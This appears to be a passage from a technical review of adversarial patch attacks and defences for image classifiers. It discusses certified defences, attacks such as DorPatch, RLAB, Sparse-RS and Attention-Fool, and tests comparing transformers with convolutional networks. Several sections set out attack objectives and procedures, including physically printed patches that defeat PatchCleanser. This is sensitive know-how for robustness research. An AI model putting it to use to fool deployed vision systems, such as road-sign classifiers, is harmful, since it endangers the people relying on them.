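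MRCert can certify patched images, but it certifies fewer clean ones than PatchCURE. Its ordinary certified accuracy was 57.8% for 16-pixel patches and 39.5% for 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE's was 63.5% and 53.4%. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as PatchCURE's, at 81.3% for both patch sizes. Voting defences can also certify patched images, but the best one in the comparison had only 71.4% clean accuracy and a round-trip score of 30.5% for 16-pixel patches.

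A label with a valid certificate can still be wrong. MRCert guarantees that the defence would give the clean image the same label, but the defence mislabels nearly a fifth of clean ImageNet images. The guarantee also assumes that the image has at most one patch of the stated size.

### Other shapes and several patches

A certificate against squares covers any shape that fits inside the square, but not a long thin strip with the same number of pixels. Chiang and colleagues trained their large network on squares and then recomputed its interval bounds for other shapes. The table shows the percentage of images certified.

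| Dataset and number of pixels | Square | Diamond | Parallelogram | Rectangle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 92.3 | – | 92.5 |
| MNIST, 16 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 55.4 | 46.7 |
| MNIST, 25 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 32.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 49.8 | – | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 25.1 | 29.0 |

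Chiang and colleagues found the results surprisingly good, and on CIFAR-10 most drops in certified accuracy are small. But on MNIST, certified accuracy for 25 pixels falls from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. This may be because a 25-pixel line spans almost the whole width of an MNIST image and can cross out a digit. In some cases the rectangles had slightly more pixels than the squares, so those comparisons exaggerate the effect of shape.

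The training carried over between shapes here, but each figure comes from a separate proof for the shape in its column, so the 59.7% guarantee for squares does not apply to lines.

PatchCleanser can defend against another patch shape without new training, as long as its masks cover that shape. To defend against any rectangle of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues used six mask shapes, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels. They then enlarged the masks to allow for the steps between mask positions. For example, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so the 12 by 83 shape covers it. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares alone.

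To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser replaces each single mask with a pair of masks and each pair with a set of four. It certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images against two squares that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one square covering 2%. The provable guarantee is therefore much weaker when an attacker splits the same area in two.

Interval bounds can even cover pixels scattered across the whole image. If an attacker may change any $k$ input values between 0 and 1, the output of a neuron in the first layer can move by at most the sum of its $k$ largest weights, ignoring signs:

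$$|z'_i - z_i| \le \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top } k} |W_{ij}|$$

The later layers work as before. Chiang and colleagues certified 86.8% of MNIST images and 25.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to ten scattered pixels, which is about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 37.0%.

### An attack that spreads beyond the masks

PatchCleanser's proof requires a mask that covers everything the attacker has changed. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2024) violates this condition by changing blocks of 7 by 7 pixels all over the picture. An attacker allowed to change 3% of a 224-by-224-pixel image can change about 30 such blocks.

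Scattering the blocks is not enough to make the patch survive masking. An earlier sticker attack, RP2, also spreads its changes, but blanking out some of the stickers often spoils the effect of the rest. In every optimisation step, DorPatch therefore makes 128 copies of the patched image, blanks out random squares in each, and adjusts the patch so that the wrong label persists in all of them. Blanking one square per copy during optimisation is enough to make PatchCleanser return a wrong label. With two, the wrong label can also pass the test over all pairs of masks.

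With $M$ for the choice of blocks and $\Delta$ for their content, the attack minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{grp}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{den}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{str}}$$

The first term rewards a wrong label. $L_{\text{grp}}$ keeps the number of blocks small, $L_{\text{den}}$ spreads them evenly over the picture, and $L_{\text{str}}$ favours smooth or edge-like changes in busy areas, where people are less likely to notice them. Each block is either chosen or not, which gives no useful gradient, so He and colleagues first let each block be partly transparent, keep the ones with the highest weights, and then optimise their content.

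The classifier also has to give every masked copy the same wrong label, or PatchCleanser will detect the disagreement. The attack therefore starts without a target label and after a while targets the most common wrong one.

He and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had labelled correctly. The table shows percentages for attacks that change 3% of the image, with masks made for patches of that size.

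| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with PatchCleanser | Wrong label that passes the test over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmon's single patch | 6.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| RP2 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0.8 |
| DorPatch | 4.4 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| DorPatch without blanked squares | 4.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |

The last row shows that nearly all of DorPatch's advantage comes from preparing the patch for the masks. When the attack could change 12% of the image, PatchCleanser's accuracy fell to 1.0%, and it gave 87.1% of the images a wrong label that passed the test.

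He and colleagues describe these wrong labels as certified. The test over all pairs shows that adding one more patch of the assumed size to any of these images would not change its label. It doesn't show that the label is right, because the attacked image differs from the clean one by some 30 blocks, not one patch. PatchCleanser's theorem still holds, and under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack outside the threat model doesn't break the defence. But an operator who takes agreement among the masks as proof of a correct label can be misled.

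DorPatch is in effect an adaptive attack, because its blanked squares closely imitate PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks. The DorPatch paper, however, describes an attacker with full access to the network and no knowledge of the defence. The attack didn't need the defence's exact settings, since accuracy was about the same with masks made for patches of 3%, 6% and 12%.

PatchCleanser could cover the blocks with several masks at once. But when one study tested the first round with pairs of masks, accuracy against the 3% attack rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. By the study's count, both rounds would take about 198,000 predictions per image with pairs of masks and about 25 million with triples, which makes covering 30 separate blocks this way infeasible.

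Adversarial training helped a little. When DorPatch changed 3% of each CIFAR-10 image, a network trained on Wu and colleagues' adversarial rectangles kept 29.6% accuracy, while the same architecture trained normally kept 2.3%. When DorPatch changed 12% of the image, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.9%. He and colleagues expected training on DorPatch's own images to work better but did not try it because it required too much computation.

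DorPatch also worked when printed. To test this, He and colleagues printed two photographs of street signs, stuck cut-out pieces of the patch onto them, and filmed them from different angles and distances and in different light. With 12% of the picture changed, PatchCleanser labelled at most 2.4% of 1,000 video frames correctly. Against a single inconspicuous patch, it labelled between 66.4% and 91.4% correctly, depending on the masks. The frames all show the same two pictures, so they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials. Preparing the pieces took about half an hour, compared with five minutes for the single patch.

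The attacker needs good access to the network. Patches that were made for one network, DenseNet-121, and changed 6% of the image fooled another, ResNet-50, in 45.3% of cases. He and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the model secret until someone finds a better defence. This lowers the risk, but certified defences were supposed to make such secrecy unnecessary.

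## Experiments that vary the type of distortion

DorPatch defeated PatchCleanser by changing many small blocks when the defence was set up to handle one square. Other patch defences depend on other properties of a patch, such as high contrast, sharp edges or a bright spot in the network's saliency map. Testing a defence on a distortion that lacks one of these properties shows how much the defence depends on it. Few researchers have made that comparison directly. More often, researchers test a new kind of attack only on undefended networks, and readers have to infer from a defence's design how well it would work against that attack.

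### Noise, blur and dead pixels in small squares

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAB, an attack that works with any distortion, or "filter", the user supplies. RLAB uses the class probabilities but not the network's weights, and proceeds as follows.

1. Cut the image into squares of 2 by 2 pixels. An ImageNet image gives 12,544 of them.
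2. Apply the filter to each square separately and measure how the probability of the true class changes. For squares that already carry a distortion, measure the effect of restoring them.
3. Rank the squares in two lists. The first starts with those where distortion does most harm, and the second with those where restoring the original pixels makes least difference.
4. Let a learned policy decide how many squares to take from the top of each list, then distort the squares from the first list and restore those from the second.
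5. Repeat until the label changes or 3,500 steps have passed.
6. After a success, remove any distortion that the wrong label doesn't need.

The policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the two lists, the class probabilities and the size of the total change over the last four steps. *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, by Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, describes an earlier version that used only noise. In that version, the policy chose a number $N$ of at most 8, and RLAB then distorted $N+1$ squares and restored $N$, so each step added about one distorted square. Restoring squares lets the attack correct a poor early choice, so it does not have to plan many steps ahead.

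The reward compares progress with cost. With $p_y$ for the probability of the true class and $p_k$ for those of the next most likely classes, progress is the rise in

$$\mathrm{PD} = -\frac{1}{\log(1/p_y)} + \sum_k \frac{1}{\log(1/p_k)}$$

and the reward for a step is $\Delta\mathrm{PD}/\Delta L_2$. The cost $L_2$ is the distance from the original image, the square root of the sum of all squared changes to pixel values. Suppose there are only two classes. Lowering the true class from 90% to 60% raises PD by about 8.2, while lowering it from 60% to 50% adds only 0.9. The policy therefore earns most of its reward by breaking the network's confidence, and little for the last push that changes the label.

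The researchers tested four filters on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. All four changed the label of every image.

| Filter | Setting | Reported queries, average | Average L2 | Largest L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | variance 0.005 | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
| Brightness | lowered by 0.1 | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 1 | 201 | 5.33 | 9.3 |
| Dead pixels | half the pixels in a square | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

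The identical success rates are weak evidence of which distortion the network resists best, because RLAB has no limit on L2 and can keep adding distortion. The other columns do differ, but the ranking depends on the measure. Dead pixels have the largest L2 but need the fewest steps. A dead pixel that turns from mid-grey to black adds 0.75 to the squared distance, so an L2 of 13.58 corresponds to about 250 such pixels, or 0.5% of the image. Noise of the chosen strength adds about 0.015 per pixel, so an L2 of 2.48 corresponds to about 400 pixels if no square receives noise twice. The dead-pixel attack may therefore alter fewer pixels than the noise attack.

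The size of the squares matters more than the filter. With noise, average L2 rose from 2.48 for 2 by 2 squares to 11.29 for 4 by 4 and 63.45 for 32 by 32. One layer of the same noise over the entire image would give an L2 of about 27, so the distortion is no longer local with the largest squares.

A defence built for patches would probably struggle with these images. The altered squares can lie anywhere in the picture, so a defence can't assume that the distortion is confined to a single region. The noise has low contrast, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Blur removes edges, whereas *Local Gradients Smoothing* looks for places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Sarkar and colleagues did not run RLAB against any patch defence, so this is an inference from how the defences work.

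To test whether training on one attack's images protects against another, ResNet-50 was retrained for five epochs on CIFAR-10 images from RLAB, from Square Attack or from SimBA, another black-box attack that changes the whole image. After training on RLAB's images, the network misclassified 7.8% of images under SimBA and 51.6% under Square Attack. After training on SimBA's images, it misclassified 55.8% under Square Attack and 88.6% under RLAB. RLAB's images seem to have given broader protection, although about half of the Square Attack images still fooled the network. The results don't include each network's error rate against the attack it was trained on, so they don't show how much protection was lost in the transfer. The comparison also favours RLAB as an attack, because it can make larger changes than its rivals.

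### What RLAB counts as a query

Sarkar and colleagues' main claim for RLAB is that it needs few queries. They report an average of 178 in their comparison with other attacks, against 401 for Square Attack on the same network. But a classifier returns one set of probabilities per image, so measuring the effect of distorting each square separately takes 12,544 modified images. One round of measurements would exceed the limit of 3,500 queries more than three times over, so the reported average cannot include it. On CIFAR-10, one round takes 256 images, but the reported average is 60 queries.

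The reported number appears to count steps. In the pseudocode, the limit of 3,500 applies to rounds of the main loop, and the researchers say the measurement takes little computation and runs in parallel on a graphics processor. If the measurement happens at every step, as described earlier, an average attack would send over two million images to the network, not counting the measurements for restoring squares.

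Someone testing their own network may not mind running many images, since it is easy to process them in large batches. An attacker who has to send images to an online service would pay for each one, and the service could notice the attack.

The competing attacks were also tested under different conditions. They had budgets of 10,000 queries, and most of their L2 values come from the papers that introduced them. Square Attack had to stay within an L2 of 5. RLAB's noise attacks all met that limit, but its average blur attack exceeded it, and its average dead-pixel attack was nearly three times the limit. Unlike Square Attack, RLAB also requires training. Its policy was trained on 80% of the validation images, and the query counts exclude that training.

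The L2 values are uncertain. The average for noise is 4.01 in the earlier version and 2.48 in the later paper, with the same noise level and square size. In the later paper's test of noise levels, the average falls from 5.31 at a variance of 0.001 to 2.48 at 0.005, then rises to 6.24 at 0.01, and the researchers don't explain why.

### A few scattered pixels

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) noted in *Sparse-RS* that CornerSearch, an older attack that tries changes at each pixel in turn, needs eight queries to the classifier per pixel before it starts combining changes. That is about 400,000 queries for one ImageNet image, 40 times the query limit in their comparison.

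Their own attack uses random search. It picks $k$ pixels at random and sets each colour channel to 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of the pixels for others with new random colours, and it keeps the swap only if it lowers the margin

$$f_y(x') - \max_{c\neq y} f_c(x')$$

between the score of the true class and the best other score. A negative margin means a wrong label. The attack swaps fewer pixels as it goes on, much as a gradient attack might shorten its steps.

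By changing 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) with at most 10,000 queries, the attack left VGG-16 wrong on 98.2% of 500 ImageNet images and ResNet-50 wrong on 95.8%. These error rates include images the networks misclassified before the attack. A version of projected gradient descent adapted to scattered pixels reached only 87.0% and 81.2%, although it had full access to the networks. A white-box attack is therefore not necessarily the stronger test here, because choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem for which gradients are a poor guide.

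The same framework can also optimise the position and content of a patch. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels made this way succeeded on 87.8% of images with VGG and 79.5% with ResNet. It covered eight times as many pixels as the scattered attack but did worse on both networks with the same query limit. The scattered attack's figures include images that were misclassified before the attack, but these are too few to explain the whole gap, so being free to scatter pixels helped a black-box attacker more than having a much larger area to change.

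Most patch defences assume that the altered pixels are close together. Hayes's defence discards small salient regions before it masks anything, so it would tend to leave isolated pixels unmasked. *Local Gradients Smoothing* acts on a 15 by 15 block only if the average gradient in it is high, and one extreme pixel on a plain background barely raises that average. A median filter might work better against scattered pixels than it did against patches, because it removes isolated pixels. Interval bounds can certify some images against scattered pixels, though only a minority on CIFAR-10.

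Adversarial training against faint changes to the whole image did not protect two CIFAR-10 networks from changes to a few pixels. When Croce and colleagues changed 24 pixels, about 2% of each image, the networks mislabelled 85.7% and 81.0% of the images.

### Patches that are hard to see

A patch can stay in one square and still evade detection if it blends in. Dutta and Zhang first choose its position by giving every possible square the score

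$$G = \sum_{(k,l)\,\in\,\text{square}} J_y(k,l)\,\big(\sigma_{kl}+\lambda\big)$$

where $J_y$ measures how strongly each part of the image supports the true class, $\sigma$ measures how much neighbouring pixels already vary, and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

The attack then starts from the original pixels. With $g$ for the gradient averaged over the three colour channels and $\eta$ for the step size, it updates each pixel $\delta$ by

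$$\delta \leftarrow \delta\,\big(1-\eta\, g\,(\sigma+\lambda)\big)$$

All three of a pixel's colour values change by the same factor, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue, unless a value reaches the limit of the displayable range. The changes are largest where the texture is busiest.

Dutta and Zhang tested six defences of ResNet-50 against patches of 84 by 84 pixels, which cover 14% of the image. Of these, Jujutsu uses saliency to find the patch and repairs the image with a generative network, while DiffPAD, like DIFFender, uses a diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of patched images that the network still labelled "toaster", the attacker's chosen label.

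| Defence | Brown's patch | Karmon's patch | GDPA | Faint patch, at most 16/255 per value | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 100 |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

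Patch size can't explain these results, since the conspicuous patches of Brown and Karmon were just as large. The faint patch is made by ordinary projected gradient descent inside a square, with a limit on how much each pixel value can change, and it beats most of the defences without any special hiding technique. Low contrast alone therefore accounts for much of the damage. Only SAC stops most of the faint patches, and IAP's careful placement and colouring matter most against that defence.

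The attack also weakens the assumption that a patch draws the network's attention. In about 70% of IAP's images, the most salient point lay outside the patch, so a defence that masks the most salient region would often miss the patch. In a test, 28 participants identified the altered image in only 4.2% of pairs for IAP, compared with 94.5% for the faint patch.

The table counts only "toaster" labels, so a low figure doesn't mean the network recovered the correct label. IAP also becomes less effective as the patch shrinks. Since the patch is still a single square, PatchCleanser's proof covers it if the masks are large enough, but few images can be certified with masks that large.

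### Faint changes inside a large region

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, varied the size of the distorted region. They took standard attacks that normally make faint changes to the whole image and confined them to a central area. They attacked Inception v3 on 50 ImageNet images from nine classes. The figures are the percentage of images on which each attack caused an error within 250 steps.

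| Share of pixels open to change | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 100 | 100 | 84 | 36 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 82 | 88 | 82 | 72 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the total squared change but sets no fixed limit per pixel, so it can make up for a smaller area with larger changes. Projected gradient descent, which was limited to a change of 0.02 per pixel value, lost most of its success as the area shrank. It needed about 24 times as many steps in the smallest region as in the full image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed about seven times as many.

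With only 50 images, the drop from 82% to 72% is five images and could easily be chance, but the drop from 100% to 36% is too large to be chance. For projected gradient descent, the range between the largest and smallest change grew by 289% in the smallest region. With steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, that range could at most double, so the attack may not have kept to its stated limit.

Reddy and Gujral tested no defences. Chen and Wei's defence outlines a patch by tracing its sharp border, and *Local Gradients Smoothing* dims areas of high contrast, but a region filled with faint noise has no sharp border and little contrast. The region also covers a quarter of the picture, including the centre, where the object usually is, so a defence that found and removed it would remove much of the object too.

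### Purification under blur, occlusion and warping

Most purification methods expect an attacker to add a faint pattern to an image. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, built a purifier for other distortions. It assumes that someone produced the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ from a clean image $x$ by a known type of distortion $f$ with unknown settings $\varepsilon$, and it searches for both $x$ and $\varepsilon$ by minimising

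$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x+\text{noise})-x\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\,\phi(\varepsilon) + \lambda_2\,\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-f(x,\varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error that a diffusion model $D$ makes when removing added noise, and it is small if $x$ looks like a natural picture. The second term penalises strong distortions. The third requires that distorting $x$ reproduces the image that the defence received. For blur, $\varepsilon$ is the blurring kernel. For a patch, it is the patch's content, position and size, and for warping it is a map of how far each pixel moves.

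The tests used 512 road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels from GTSRB. Blur and warping affected the whole image, so only the patch, a 7 by 7 square, was a local distortion. The table shows accuracy under attack in percent.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warping | Added pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training on the same type | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
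| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| LM, another purifier | 53.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| NAPPure, told the type | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure-joint, not told the type | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

LM is the clearest example of a defence whose performance doesn't carry over from one type of distortion to another. It is the better of the two older purifiers against added patterns, but against patches it does no better than no defence. NAPPure does much better than both, but its main version is given the type of distortion in advance. The joint version assumes a mixture of all four types and has to infer which are present. It scores 11 to 17 points lower without being given the type. It also still relies on those four types, so a distortion of another type might defeat it.

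The patch test also favours NAPPure, because the attack always puts the patch at the centre of the image and NAPPure starts its search near the centre. Patches near the edge would be a fairer test. Nan and colleagues call their attack white-box but do not explain how they obtained gradients through as many as 500 rounds of purification. Kassis and colleagues traced inflated scores for other purifiers to inaccurate gradients, so NAPPure's true robustness could be well below these figures.

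NAPPure's advantage over DiffPure was smaller on ImageNet. Against patches of 50 by 50 pixels, NAPPure had 48.1% accuracy and DiffPure had 43.0%, but with 512 images this difference could be due to chance. Under blur, their accuracies were almost equal, at 21.5% and 20.8%.

### Distortions that were absent from training

Comparing columns in such a table is risky, because the attacks differ in strength. The undefended road-sign network kept 57.4% accuracy under blur and 1.6% under warping, so a defence's lower score under warping may only reflect a stronger attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, corrected for this. (This is Daniel Kang, not the Kang of DIFFender.) They divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against that same attack could achieve, summed over six strengths $\varepsilon_k$:

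$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

A score of 50 means that the network is half as accurate under attack $A$ as networks trained specifically against it. Using several strengths also avoids the common error of concluding from mild distortions alone that a defence carries over to other types. A network trained against another distortion seemed to resist mild warping, but tests with stronger warping showed that the protection had not carried over.

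Their test, ImageNet-UA, averages this score over six attacks that the defence must not train on. The attacks include warping, artificial fog and artificial snow, whose flakes cover small areas of the image, but not adversarial patches. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes against faint changes to the image, and varied the limit on how much each pixel value could change.

| Limit in training (of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on the trained attack | Average score on unseen attacks |
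|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carries over to unseen attacks, since even the last network scores more than twice as high on them as an ordinary one. But raising the training limit for the known attack beyond 4 to 8 made the network worse against the others. Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain this, since a network trained with a limit on the total squared change had 76.8% clean accuracy and scored 50.7 on the unseen attacks, the best result among the networks trained with either kind of limit.

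Wu and colleagues got better results with patches, since training on plain rectangles also protected against spectacle frames and stickers. All three are visible coverings that can contain almost any pattern, so the attack used in training resembled the later ones. Noise and blur in small squares are less alike. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a vision transformer kept 81.7% accuracy under RLAB's noise and 59.7% under its blur, while an adversarially trained ResNet did better under blur.

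A defence can do well on average across distortions and still fail completely on one of them. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The attacks included warping, colour changes and several kinds of faint pattern, but again no patches. The paper scored each network by its average and by its worst result relative to the best network for each attack. Defences had improved on the average, but all 16 networks were less accurate than random guessing against their worst attack. That result depends heavily on the strongest settings, so it doesn't mean that the networks fail against mild versions of every attack.

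Even the worst result for a single attack type can be too kind. An attacker may choose a different distortion for each image. If $r(x,P)$ is 1 when the network labels image $x$ correctly under distortion $P$ and 0 otherwise, then for a set $K$ of distortions

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{P\in K} r(x,P)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{P\in K}\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x,P)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x,P)\big]$$

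On road signs, NAPPure-joint's accuracy averages 59.3% across the four types of distortion and is 37.4% on the worst type. The share of images it classifies correctly under all four attacks could be anything from 0% to 37.4%, depending on whether the attacks fool the same images or different ones. A tester who keeps the result for every image can find this share by counting those images.

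## Experiments that vary the target model and the dataset

NAPPure's lead over DiffPure against patches was much smaller on ImageNet than on road signs. The images and the classifier both changed, so the results don't show which change reduced the lead. Most comparisons of models or datasets have this problem, because researchers usually download already trained networks that differ in architecture, size, training data and training method. A few studies have held most of these fixed.

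### How a local change spreads through a network

In a convolutional network, a small patch at first alters only the features whose receptive fields overlap it. It affects a wider area with each layer, but features from clean areas still contribute to the final scores and can outweigh the altered ones.

In a vision transformer, a patch can affect everything in one step. The network converts each block of the image into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token from which it later reads the label. In every layer, each token becomes a weighted average of all the tokens. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, write this in simplified form as

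$$x_i^{l} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,x_j^{l-1}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}}$$

where the score $Z_{ij}$ says how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are called attention. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 197 tokens, so with equal scores each has a weight of 0.5%. If a patch raises the score of its own block by 5, the block's weight rises to 43%. If it raises the score by 10, the weight is 99%, and nearly everything the other tokens take in comes from the attacker.

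Attention also lets a transformer ignore image blocks that carry no information. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues blanked out a random half of the blocks in ImageNet images. The convolutional network ResNet-50 labelled 0.1% of these images correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, labelled 70% correctly. DeiT is trained on heavily altered images, which may account for part of that gap.

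### Transformers and convolutional networks trained alike

If attention works this way, a transformer should cope better with accidental damage than a convolutional network does, but worse with a deliberate attack. Gu and colleagues tested both predictions. They trained ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small (also called DeiT-S), and ResNet-18 with the same settings as DeiT-tiny. The networks in each pair had similar clean accuracy (78.8% and 79.9% for the larger pair), and they used only images that both networks labelled correctly.

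The tests of accidental damage applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to random blocks. The attack tests ran Karmon's method for up to 10,000 steps on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each aligned exactly with the transformer's grid. The table shows the percentage of images that each network misclassified.

| Network | 32 corrupted blocks | 96 corrupted | All 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial block | 2 adversarial | 4 adversarial |
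|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

Both predictions held. One adversarial block covers 0.5% of the image, and it fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50.

Several further tests point to attention as the cause. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into the same blocks but has no attention, failed on 31.4% of images with one adversarial block, about as many as ResNet-50. Swin transformers, which compute attention only within small windows, were as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues also divided the scores $Z_{ij}$ by a constant $T$ greater than 1, which evens out the weights. With $T=2$, a block whose score is 10 above the others gets a weight of 43% instead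 of 99%. This made DeiT more robust while only slightly reducing its accuracy on clean images, and it had little effect on Swin.

Gu and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was most vulnerable to patches in the centre of the image, while DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, which could have explained ResNet-18's weakness there. The researchers therefore repeated the ResNet-18 test on photographs whose subject was in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable position. They suggest this is because central pixels influence more of a convolutional network's features.

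The choice of target model affects defences that use gradients to locate a patch. With a 16-pixel patch, the largest gradient for the true class fell inside the patch in 0.2% of cases for ResNet-50 and 8.3% for DeiT-small. A defence that masked only the point with the largest gradient would do better on DeiT-small, a transformer, but would still miss the patch in more than 90% of cases.

### Why other studies ranked them differently

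Naseer and colleagues concluded the opposite about patches. In their tests, transformers withstood Brown's universal patches better than convolutional networks did, even when the transformers were smaller. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) agree with Gu and colleagues, and their experiments help explain the conflicting conclusions.

A gradient attack can change a transformer's output by altering either the content of the tokens or the attention weights. The weights are hard to attack this way because the derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $\alpha_{ij}(1-\alpha_{ij})$, which is close to zero whenever the weight is near 0 or 1. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient in trained transformers and found that the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An ordinary attack therefore barely exploits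 attention, which is the transformer's main weakness. The effect on a test resembles gradient masking, although nobody designed the network to hide its gradients.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss on the scores themselves, before the exponential flattens them. For a patch in block $i^*$ and $n$ tokens, one attention unit contributes

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} Z_{j i^*}$$

so raising the loss draws all the tokens towards the patch. A variant raises only the class token's score for the patch. The attack combines the losses from all layers with a smooth maximum, so that it can concentrate on the units that are easiest to mislead.

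The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that each model labelled correctly when the image contained a 16 by 16 pixel patch. The random search is the patch attack of Croce and colleagues. Momentum means that each step also follows the average direction of earlier steps. The last column gives results for a version of DeiT-B that takes 384 by 384 pixel images.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, 384 pixels |
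|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Corner, random search | 70.8 | 49.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 |
| Corner, gradient attack | 55.1 | 13.5 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| Corner, with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| Corner, momentum and class-token loss | – | 0.1 | 13.1 | 40.6 |
| Centre, with momentum | 31.1 | 2.4 | 20.9 | 42.3 |
| Centre, momentum and class-token loss | – | 0.2 | 11.7 | 45.9 |

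ViT-B and DeiT-B are clearly less robust than ResNet-50 under every attack. The 384-pixel network can rank above or below ResNet-50, depending on the attack and the patch position. It ties with ResNet-50 under random search, is slightly more robust under the plain gradient attack, is less robust when the attack uses momentum, and is much more robust when the patch moves to the centre. The comparison also favours the 384-pixel network, because a 16-by-16-pixel patch covers 0.17% of its larger image and 0.5% of ResNet-50's.

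Lovisotto and colleagues had to rescale the queries and keys, the numbers from which the network computes attention scores, to make different attention units comparable. Without this step, the version of the attack that targets all tokens reduced ViT-B's accuracy only to 81.6%, instead of 0.1%. Someone who skipped the rescaling and didn't also run a standard attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

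The universal patches that Naseer and colleagues used are a weaker test than patches optimised for each image. Gu and colleagues chose not to use universal patches because those the size of one block fool the classifier on very few images. A patch that fails on most images gives only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, so comparing two such bounds gives little evidence of which true accuracy is higher.

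### Alignment with the grid

A 16-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel image in 43,681 positions, but it covers exactly one block in only 196 of them. In the others, it covers parts of two or four blocks. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions, the patches' success rate against DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. They report that DeiT was still more vulnerable than ResNet, so alignment accounts for a large part of the gap between the architectures but not all of it.

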